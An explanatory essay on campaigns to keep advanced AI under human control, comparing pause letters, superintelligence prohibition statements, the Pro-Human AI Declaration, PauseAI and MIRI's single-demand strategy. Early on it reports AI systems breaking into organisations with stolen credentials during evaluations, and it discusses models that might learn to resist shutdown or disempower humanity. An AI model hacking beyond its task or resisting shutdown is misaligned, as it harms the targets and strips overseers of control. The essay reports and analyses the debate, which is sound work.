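# Shared Coalition Positions and Pause Demands in the Campaign to Control Advanced AI

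## What is being demanded, and by whom

Since 2023, researchers, advocacy groups, politicians and some AI companies have published statements on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. Most of them worry that developers will build systems nobody can steer or switch off, but they ask for different things. Some want work on the strongest systems to stop for a while, some want a lasting ban on one kind of system, and others would settle for compulsory testing or the means to slow down later. The debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and above all superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

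Developers make an AI model by running an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, until the model performs well. No engineer can reliably read a goal off those numbers or write one in. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants superintelligence stopped, build their case on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, while training does not dependably produce the goals that developers intended. A system far more capable than people could then disempower humanity for good, they argue. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction,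 if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The median answer was therefore below 10%, although Scher gave the median view as "something like a 10% chance" in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

Incidents in 2026 made the subject less hypothetical. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI had broken into the start-up Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Breaking out of a test is far short of taking control of a society, and some experts doubt that one leads to the other. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers fears of a takeover overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because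 people will get most of what they read through AI.

### Pause, prohibition, pacing and standards

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI more capable than a stated level. The best-known example is the 2023 proposal that every laboratory stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for six months.

A prohibition is a ban on building superintelligence that lasts until stated conditions are met. It has no fixed end date, so it could last for decades. Scher and colleagues have drafted one as an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would outlaw any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic used to train a model). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it in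 a monitored facility. Some existing models were trained with more computation than the agreement would allow, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly four times the limit. People could keep using today's models, but companies could not train stronger ones the same way.

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, or having the tools to do so if needed. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the US government to help build the means of slowing down in case it becomes necessary. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, distinguished pacing from pausing that November. In an essay quoted by KTVU, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", then argued in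 the next sentence for slowing down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks. For that model, the delay looks much like a pause, but it is voluntary, binds only one company, and sets no level that rivals must stay under.

Mandatory safety standards let development continue but require developers to pass certain tests, or have certain protections in place, before training or releasing a model. Amodei proposes "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. The Trump administration has instead opted for a voluntary arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, TVW reports. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) includes another plan among the proposals of that July. It would also begin with voluntary reviews and might later move to binding rules. Few industry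 leaders oppose outside testing itself. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published similar proposals by then, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

Three short texts set the terms of the debate. The earliest, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on extreme technological risks since 2014. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system stronger than GPT-4. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

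The letter also called for developers and policymakers to work together on governance measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, auditing, legal liability, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Someone who wanted the pause but disliked the liability rules could only sign the whole letter or not sign it.

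Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time it became public on 29 March, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a few DeepMind researchers. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers acknowledged that not every signer fully agreed with them, and that pranksters or malicious actors had added false names before the official launch.

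The heads of the leading companies did not sign the letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The laboratories did not comply either. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* notes that OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025.

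On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no law or pause and is addressed to no one, so it makes no specific demand of governments or companies. The organisers thought that experts found it hard to voice their gravest concerns, and wanted each of them to see how many others shared those concerns.

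This time Altman signed, as did Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Other signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Bill Gates, professors from Chinese universities and a sitting congressman. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign. Their absence fits what they have said elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) quotes LeCun dismissing existential risk as "complete B.S." Musk and Wozniak did not sign either.

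Altman did not sign the pause letter in March, and he faulted it for having too little technical detail. At most ten weeks later, he signed a one-sentence statement that had no technical detail and, as Fortune remarked at the time, no call for a pause. This is good evidence that the demand for a pause had kept him from signing the letter.

The Future of Life Institute made another demand on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't specify who should impose the ban or how, though in practice only governments could. The definition of superintelligence is also loose. The preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch release,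 *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which appears on the institute's website under a later date as Hardin (2026), uses "most". A system that outperformed all humans on two thirds of cognitive tasks would meet the release's definition but not the preamble's.

The signature count on the statement's website passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed. So did Steve Bannon, who served Donald Trump, Susan Rice, who served Barack Obama, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Altman and Amodei did not sign, Gizmodo reported, and neither did Musk or Mustafa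 Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, although the institute published comments by all four alongside the statement. Suleyman had signed the extinction statement in 2023, when he ran a smaller company.

The wording also shaped the opposition. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by thezvi, who signed the statement, follows the argument at its launch. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that any actual policy behind the sentence "would not feel nice to sign", since stopping superintelligence everywhere seemed to him to need a global body with almost unchecked power. He also wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply been that nobody should ever build it. The condition bothered him because he could not see how research would proceed if safety had to be proved first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, had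 assumed that the drafters included the condition to win over people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered the broader complaint about vagueness by pointing out that reformers called for a ban on child labour before anyone had settled what counted as a child or as labour.

Some of the change between 2023 and 2025 may be a change of mind rather than a response to different wording. More than two years passed between the extinction statement and the call for a prohibition, and the companies grew far larger. But what their heads wrote later points to the demand as the obstacle. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman favour "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", yet call it imperative to go on building smarter AI. That position is compatible with the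 22-word statement of 2023 but hard to reconcile with a prohibition whose end depends on other people's consent. Altman has found it easier to back a milder request, and told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the language of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Strength, bundling and breadth

These statements differ in strength, bundling and breadth, which people often merge into a single scale by calling the statements more or less radical. Strength is how much developers would have to stop doing, and for how long. Bundling means tying a demand to other issues, so that supporters must accept them all. Breadth is how varied the supporters are in politics, profession and belief, not how many there are.

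The table adds two later texts to those above. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a set of principles that unions, churches and AI safety groups endorsed together, and Team Human's *#TeamHuman* is a pledge that popular video creators put to their audiences. The ratings are rough judgements based on each text's wording and list of supporters.

| Statement | Strength | Bundling | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
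| Future of Life Institute's pause letter, March 2023 | High but short: no training above GPT-4 for six months | Medium: a list of governance measures | Medium: mainly academics and technologists |
| Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, May 2023 | Very low: a priority, with no measure | None | Medium: mainly experts, but with company heads |
| Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, October 2025 | High and open-ended: no superintelligence until two conditions hold | None | Very high: left and right, clergy, military, artists |
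| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Varies by principle | High: many principles at once | Very high: unions, churches, parents' groups, pause campaigners |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Low: tools for slowing down, no slowdown yet | None | Low: employees of frontier AI companies |
| Team Human's pledge | Medium: a global slowdown, with no level or length | None | Medium: online creators and their followers |

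Strength is the hardest of the three to rate, because it depends on how a government would carry out the demand. thezvi places the superintelligence statement between the two texts of 2023. He reasons that if its critics were right that superintelligence was years away, a sensible version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a practical form of the same statement, and it would forbid training runs smaller than some that companies had already completed. Russell, in the launch release, denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which would make it a very demanding standard. All these readings fit the sentence that people signed. The lighter one has quickly become harder to defend. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race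 Grow* reported a November 2026 post in which Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". The closer that comes to being true, the more AI development a prohibition would stop immediately.

A mild request does not necessarily attract a broad range of signers. *Pacing the Frontier* is one of the mildest requests in the table, but its more than 1,300 signers, according to *STATEMENT* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), come from a single industry. Because the signers build the systems, their signatures may count for more than their lack of variety would suggest.

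A single demand is the one policy request that a campaign puts before all others, and it can have the support of a broad coalition. The clearest example is the call to prohibit superintelligence. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described its signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The newsletter is sympathetic to the cause, but the list of signers supports its description. It includes both Bannon and Rice, who needed to agree on only one sentence. Groups with a single demand also join wider efforts. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, alongside the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

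## The case for a coalition around human control

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, with its 33 principles, is the main attempt to unite people who fear losing control of AI with people who have quite different complaints about it. Its supporters think politicians are more likely to restrain the most advanced systems if unions, churches and parents join AI experts in asking them to.

The Future of Life Institute organised the declaration, as it had the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. About 90 people met at a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January 2026 at the invitation of Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, Nguyen (2026) reported that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in. The guests included union representatives, church leaders, progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders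 to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump.

The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had drawn up 23 principles for AI research at a conference full of technologists, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were among those who endorsed them. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests dominate such meetings because of their size and funding. Without them, the guests agreed quickly. At least 94% of them approved each position in the declaration, which is striking for people so far apart politically. But the institute chose the guests, so the figure doesn't measure how much unions or churches in general would agree.

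The declaration came out on 4 March 2026, and its website now lists 908 people and 313 organisations. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO itself, the federation of American unions, did not. Religious signers include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed alongside Ralph Nader, Progressive Democrats of America and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Some entries add little weight, such as the photography business, the translators' training centre and several duplicates on an early list published with Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

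### What the signers agreed to

The 33 principles fall under five themes. On a generous count, 12 of them relate to control of advanced AI.

| Theme | Principles that bear on control of advanced AI | Principles about other matters |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Human control; authority to understand and override AI; no superintelligence race; off-switch; no reckless architectures; independent oversight; honesty about capabilities | None |
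| Avoiding concentration of power | Democratic authority over major transitions; no lock-in of society's future | Monopolies; shared prosperity; bailouts and exemptions; solving real problems |
| Protecting the human experience | None | Family and community; exploitation of children; children's development; testing chatbots for mental-health harms; labels on AI content; AI posing as human; addiction |
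| Human agency and liberty | None | Legal personhood for AI; trustworthiness; civil liberties; personal data; psychological privacy; enfeeblement of users |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | Liability for inadequate safety controls; criminal penalties for catastrophic harm; independent safety standards | AI as a shield against liability; companies' influence over regulators; tracing the cause of harm; professional duties |

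Some news reports, including Dawn's, counted 34 principles, probably because the conference version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists its principle on honesty about capabilities twice.

If governments enacted the control principles, powerful systems would need a mechanism that lets human operators shut them down promptly. Developers could not design systems to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If it was not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, independent overseers would review it before development and could forbid it. This is stricter than testing before release, because a company would need permission before building the system.

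The "No Superintelligence Race" principle goes furthest. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support, essentially the same two conditions as in the 2025 statement. The broadest text in the debate therefore contains one of the strongest demands, and ControlAI did not have to soften its position to sign it.

The rule against resisting shutdown covers how developers design a system, but training can produce behaviour that nobody designed. A model that learned to avoid being switched off might therefore break no rule, at least on a literal reading. The rule against autonomous self-improvement could cover more than its drafters intended. Richardson reports in *Keep the Future Human* that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, told the New Orleans meeting that Anthropic's Claude could already write and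 improve its own code. Whether that counts as autonomous depends on how much a human engineer still has to do.

Signers also commit to less than the full text. In the institute's own copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, they "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a separate statement that supports the spirit of the declaration and affirms its five themes but endorses no individual principle, so its support for the declaration doesn't show that it supports banning superintelligence. Project Liberty Institute, another signer, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition still needed work.

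Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is a more surprising case. He did not sign the 2025 superintelligence statement, but his name is on a declaration that repeats its demand in nearly the same words. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found it easier to agree with the spirit of 33 principles than to sign a single sentence asking for a ban.

### Why join forces

The argument for a coalition has five steps:

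1. Legislators respond to organised groups that can help or hurt them.
2. Few people organise around the risk of human extinction.
3. Many more are troubled by lost jobs, harm to children, surveillance and concentrated power.
4. The same few companies are behind all these problems, and many of the same laws would address them.
5. An alliance would therefore give people who worry about losing control of AI a political power that they lack on their own.

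Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration. She told Nguyen that her union acting alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but that lawmakers would get nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents joined in.

Alex McCoy reached the same conclusion from the AI safety side. He led work with the left at Humans First, an advocacy group that set out to build a mass movement on AI. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argued that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the result. If the AI safety community stays out of politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out". The industry is already involved through Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and venture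 capitalists, which has reported raising more than $75 million.

Warnings about extinction from AI have not drawn large crowds. Transformer reported that a March 2026 protest called Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The article also cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

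The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026, and 83% agreed that powerful AI needs an off-switch. A conditional ban on superintelligence had 69% support, compared with 77% for stopping companies from exploiting children through emotional attachment to AI. The institute was testing its own principles, and agreeing with a statement in an online survey requires no commitment. Still, the results suggest that most voters already agree that humans should stay in charge. The coalition's supporters need some of those voters to care enough to act, and they hope that other issues will bring them in.

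McCoy thinks concerns about job losses, surveillance, children and data centres will bring large numbers of people out to protest. "These are the things that people are feeling right now", he told Transformer, adding that such people may well also believe in Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. He borrows from community organising the rule that the people most affected should be at the centre because they will fight hardest. John Sherman, whose non-profit GuardRail Now signed the declaration, is mainly worried about extinction but believes that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

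Transformer offers more evidence of worry about jobs than of an organised movement on AI. The coalition can partly overcome this because it does not have to organise everyone from scratch. A safety group that wins over unions and churches gains access to their existing members, meeting places and people who know their legislators.

### The shared battle

The case depends most on the fourth step. Teachers who dislike chatbots and researchers who fear extinction could share a grievance without having any reason to work together, and the shared-battle argument is meant to give them one.

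The case for a coalition starts from the fact that people give AI systems their abilities and powers. A few companies decide what to build and release, and everyone else bears much of the risk with little say. These companies are pushing faulty systems into people's lives if today's AI is unreliable and overhyped, and risking everyone's survival if superintelligence is close. People who hold either view have reason to want slower research, less hype and more public control over what companies do, so they can work together to restrain the companies while still disagreeing about the technology.

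The argument was meant to end a long quarrel between AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias and exploitation, and AI safety researchers, who worry about catastrophe. Demand Progress, a progressive group whose education fund signed the declaration, considers the quarrel bad for both. Everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reasons, according to a profile in the conference version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. McCoy made the same point to Transformer, saying that lost jobs and surveillance are "symptoms" and that the disease is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" trying to concentrate enormous power in their companies.

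This argument is convincing about who the opponent is but less so about what to do, because people can oppose the same company for reasons that call for opposite policies. Someone who worries mainly about centralised control of AI, as Yann LeCun does, might want many more companies to build powerful systems, while someone who fears humans losing control of AI would usually want fewer.

Supporters of the argument also point to earlier alliances of people with different motives. Such alliances restricted genetically modified crops in some regions and held back work on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. These are better precedents for stopping a technology than for requiring off-switches and independent review, which would need regulators who understand AI systems and keep up with them for years.

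### What must be true for it to work

Above all, the shared remedies must reduce the risk of losing control, and some of them probably would. Overseers who could forbid a dangerous system before anyone built it would help prevent both a takeover and more ordinary disasters. Requiring that investigators be able to find out why an AI caused harm would push developers to understand their models better, which is valuable on almost any view of the risk.

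Liability is less certain to reduce the risk. It works by making companies pay for harm, but if humanity permanently lost control of AI, no working court would be left to make them pay. It could still help by making smaller failures expensive enough that companies became more careful before a large one. Labels on AI-generated content and limits on children's chatbots may be good policies, but they would barely affect frontier training runs. Breaking up AI monopolies might even increase the danger if it led to more developers racing each other. A coalition could win most of the 33 principles and leave the risk from superintelligence roughly unchanged.

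The partners must also use some of their power to promote the control principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added eight policies to the declaration, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. None of them would limit how capable or autonomous an AI system could become. This worries the commentator Anton Leicht, who told Transformer that a popular movement might drop existential risk altogether. McCoy calls that attitude "anti-politics". He would rather have allies with other priorities than have no allies when Congress acts.

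Finally, the allies have to be able to work together, which Humans First found difficult. The group grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, and its early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), dozens of New Yorkers from left and right attended its meeting in a church hall in March 2026. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, appeared for the right. One of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. According to Spitfire News, the organisers stressed that Humans First was nonpartisan, although its social media was full of Trump supporters.

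A month after the meeting, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who helped organise Trump's rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner that working with the left was a great idea in theory, but that the two sides used different language and worked in completely different ways. Some conservatives suspect that the group is a front for wealthy donors who want regulation. Kremer denies this and says the group has taken no money from Moskovitz.

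The change undercuts McCoy's hope of one movement spanning left and right, but it does less damage to the idea of a shared demand. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. Their request concerned control of frontier AI, and AI safety researchers would have struggled to reach them. Left and right may do better by asking for the same thing through separate organisations, which is all the declaration requires.

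### From principles to commitments

One objection is that long lists of principles commit no one to anything. The declaration has no deadlines and no draft law, so a politician could praise it for years without voting to enact any of it.

Supporters of the statement reply that it was never meant to be enough on its own. Weingarten told Nguyen that when a government will not act, the public has to make it act, and that "you start with a statement of principles". She sees it as a mission statement that keeps political opponents working toward the same goal. Allen claimed more modestly that nobody can engineer a movement and that a text like this can only inspire one.

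The institute paid for an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which began in March 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million and ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presents the campaign as a way to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley. The budget is about a ninth of what Leading the Future has reported raising. Because the institute is a charity, it cannot campaign for or against candidates, so it needs its partners to make politicians fear losing their seats.

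The campaign group Ekō is trying to turn the text into public pressure. It wants one million people to sign its *Pro Human Declaration* petition, which it plans to deliver to policymakers and company executives. It hopes the signatures will give lawmakers what its page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls a "political mandate". But the petition form names only the five themes, so a million signatures would show support for keeping humans in charge, and politicians could still argue about whether that includes a ban on superintelligence.

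The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a permanent organisation that Aguirre co-founded, has more than 50 member organisations and plans to coordinate policy work in US states, in Washington and abroad. The Future of Life Institute also held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in 2026.

The most direct reply to the objection is A Better Path, a series of essays by Aguirre that the institute published in May as a plan for putting the declaration into practice. According to the announcement, *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans* (2026), the essays address questions the declaration left open, such as what human control requires technically, who should be liable for an AI system and how countries could avoid a race. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Aguirre argued for AI tools built for particular purposes, with limits on access and safeguards outside the system. These proposals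 are much closer to something a legislature could debate, but they are the institute's own, and a union or church did not agree to them by signing the declaration.

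## The case for one demand: pause or prohibit

PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, but it doesn't campaign on all 33 of the declaration's principles. Its one public demand is a pause in developing the most powerful AI, and its volunteers press for this in more than 15 countries. MIRI also puts a single demand first, a ban on superintelligence. Both groups think that a halt is the surest way to prevent a catastrophe and that campaigners should therefore ask for it plainly.

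### The legislator who agrees and does nothing

PauseAI believes that most people already want AI to slow down, and that politicians can ignore them because nobody has organised them. In mid-2026, da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, made this case in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

They imagine an expert who convinces a member of the European Parliament that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that little time is left. She does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and no voter has written to her about it. They argue that six months of letters from constituents would have made it politically possible for her to act on the same briefing, whereas a better briefing would not have helped.

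The story is invented, but something like it happened at a conference PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position and asked for more public support. She may have been describing what held her back, or politely putting off a decision. A co-founder of PauseAI's Australian chapter had a similar experience when a politician's staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

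The sociologist Charles Tilly held that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, and PauseAI has adopted his list. Its online tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. That helps with numbers, but such a quick email shows little commitment. PauseAI relies on experienced volunteers to make the fuller case in person.

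Politicians sometimes act before any movement pushes them. One commenter on the essay noted that the US administration banned Fable, an Anthropic model, though no visible group of voters had demanded the ban. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without public pressure. But he argued that another president could reverse an overnight decision just as quickly, while a pause would need lasting commitment.

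A few American legislators have also spoken out. In August, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they were "losing control" of their technology. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A letter or a post is much less politically risky than a hard vote, so neither case is evidence against PauseAI's theory.

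### What a pause would take

Da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs five things, and that PauseAI can help supply three. The first is a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing a treaty. The second is enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive. The third is the ability to turn a sudden event into political action before attention fades. The other two, which they leave to experts and policy organisations, are a consensus among elites that pausing is the responsible course and a technical and legal plan that is ready to use.

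The claim about major powers is the hardest to accept. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, but PauseAI has no organised presence in China or elsewhere in Asia, and a separate group uses its name in the United States. One reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. In reply, Australian volunteers described a possible but indirect route to a treaty. They said their country has good relations with Washington and trades heavily with China, and that countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could propose terms that neither power would see as surrender.

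In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly about extinction, which gave PauseAI a sudden event to use. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes told supporters that they had days to act. He wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and Britain to convene a summit. Trump and Xi did agree that month to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but this was much less than the pause Fournes wanted.

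### What PauseAI means by a pause

Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and promise to back a better measure if one appears. They make it their main demand because a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand". They want a binding international treaty, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it, and they rule out asking any country to stop alone.

The *Theory of Change* on PauseAI's website includes an older proposal that fits awkwardly with that, a "unilateral supply-chain pause". Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI reasons that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. One company or government could decide this alone, but it would hold back every developer, so it is quite different from the United States halting while China continues.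 It would work less well the more chips China makes for itself.

PauseAI also gives two answers to when the pause would end. The charter PauseAI Global (2026) adopted in March calls for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and says that the group is neither against technology nor asking for a permanent stop. *Theory of Change*, on the group's website, calls for halting frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Diplomats might agree on standards within a few years, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligence. The charter therefore describes something like a long pause, while *Theory of Change* describes something closer to a prohibition.

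### Money, members and what could go wrong

PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, under 1% of what the industry's political network, Leading the Future, has reported raising. Around 200 people a month apply to volunteer. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that the money would last until October. Fournes later reported a donation that should add two months, and said that PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers if funds ran out. National chapters are supposed to raise their own money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, according to Miller, and the global organisation could cover that only until mid-2026. The British group was still marching in November, as Yeni Safak reported in *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

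PauseAI needs about $300,000 a year to survive. With $1 million it would hire more organisers and start chapters in Asia, and with $3.5 million it would add lobbyists in several countries and paid campaigns. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. His estimate calls for some caution because he is asking for the money, but PauseAI has organised a lot with very little money.

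Da Rui and Fournes also published a table of ways in which the movement could fail, summarised here.

| Failure | How it could happen | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| "West pauses, China wins" | The campaign looks Western and one-sided, and feeds the race | Ask only for a binding treaty; build a presence in Asia |
| Luddite image | People take PauseAI to be against technology | Keep a positive message, and a distance from general anti-AI feeling |
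| Capture or drift | Newcomers or outsiders pull it towards other aims | A charter, a code of conduct and a name that chapters can lose |
| Association with violence | Violent factions attach themselves to the cause | Strict non-violence; public disavowal |
| Crowding out | PauseAI takes money that would do more good elsewhere | Find new donors; shrink or merge if necessary |

They consider most of these failures reversible, but expect an association with violence to be catastrophic unless PauseAI responds fast.

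Drift is already a problem. A director of the Australian chapter estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. A participant in the February 2026 London march complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. The same person disputed the essay's claim that marchers worried about present-day harms had come round to a pause "of their own accord", since the organising groups had settled on that demand beforehand. A single demand lets people with different motives campaign together, but it doesn't align their motives.

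PauseAI has had more trouble protecting its name than its message. PauseAI US is a separate non-profit led by Holly Elmore. Elmore's *AMA* (2024) announced that the group had obtained its own charitable status, and in May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a $200,000 grant to it (*PauseAI US*, 2026). Its staff say their main work is sending volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. Elmore also tells people who work for AI companies that their work is morally wrong, in language that even some allies find abusive.

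PauseAI broke with PauseAI US over attacks on the character of people in the AI industry. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it said of these people, "We do not attack their character", and added that the problem is their actions. Several readers who welcomed the split still disliked the reason, arguing that the public needs to discuss whether the heads of AI companies are trustworthy. The charter lets PauseAI withdraw its name from a chapter, but PauseAI US isn't a chapter, so the two groups still share a name in the country that matters most to the campaign.

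### A coalition for one purpose

MIRI wants as many allies as possible and asks them to agree only on a ban on superintelligence. *Keep the Coalition Large*, published on the website for MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the suggestion that campaigners should oppose AI in general, because people who support the ban disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. A teacher who likes chatbots and an illustrator who hates image generators could both support the ban, but would disagree over a longer list of demands. The piece insists that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity" and encourages people to work on those other issues separately.

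Their model is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as a terrible threat but treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger. That allowed the two countries to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on non-proliferation while they remained rivals.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) extends the idea to a treaty. It compares a halt to the alliances that enemies have formed against a common threat. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war. MIRI argues that if governments took superintelligence as seriously, they would accept the much smaller sacrifice of giving up some of AI's benefits for a while.

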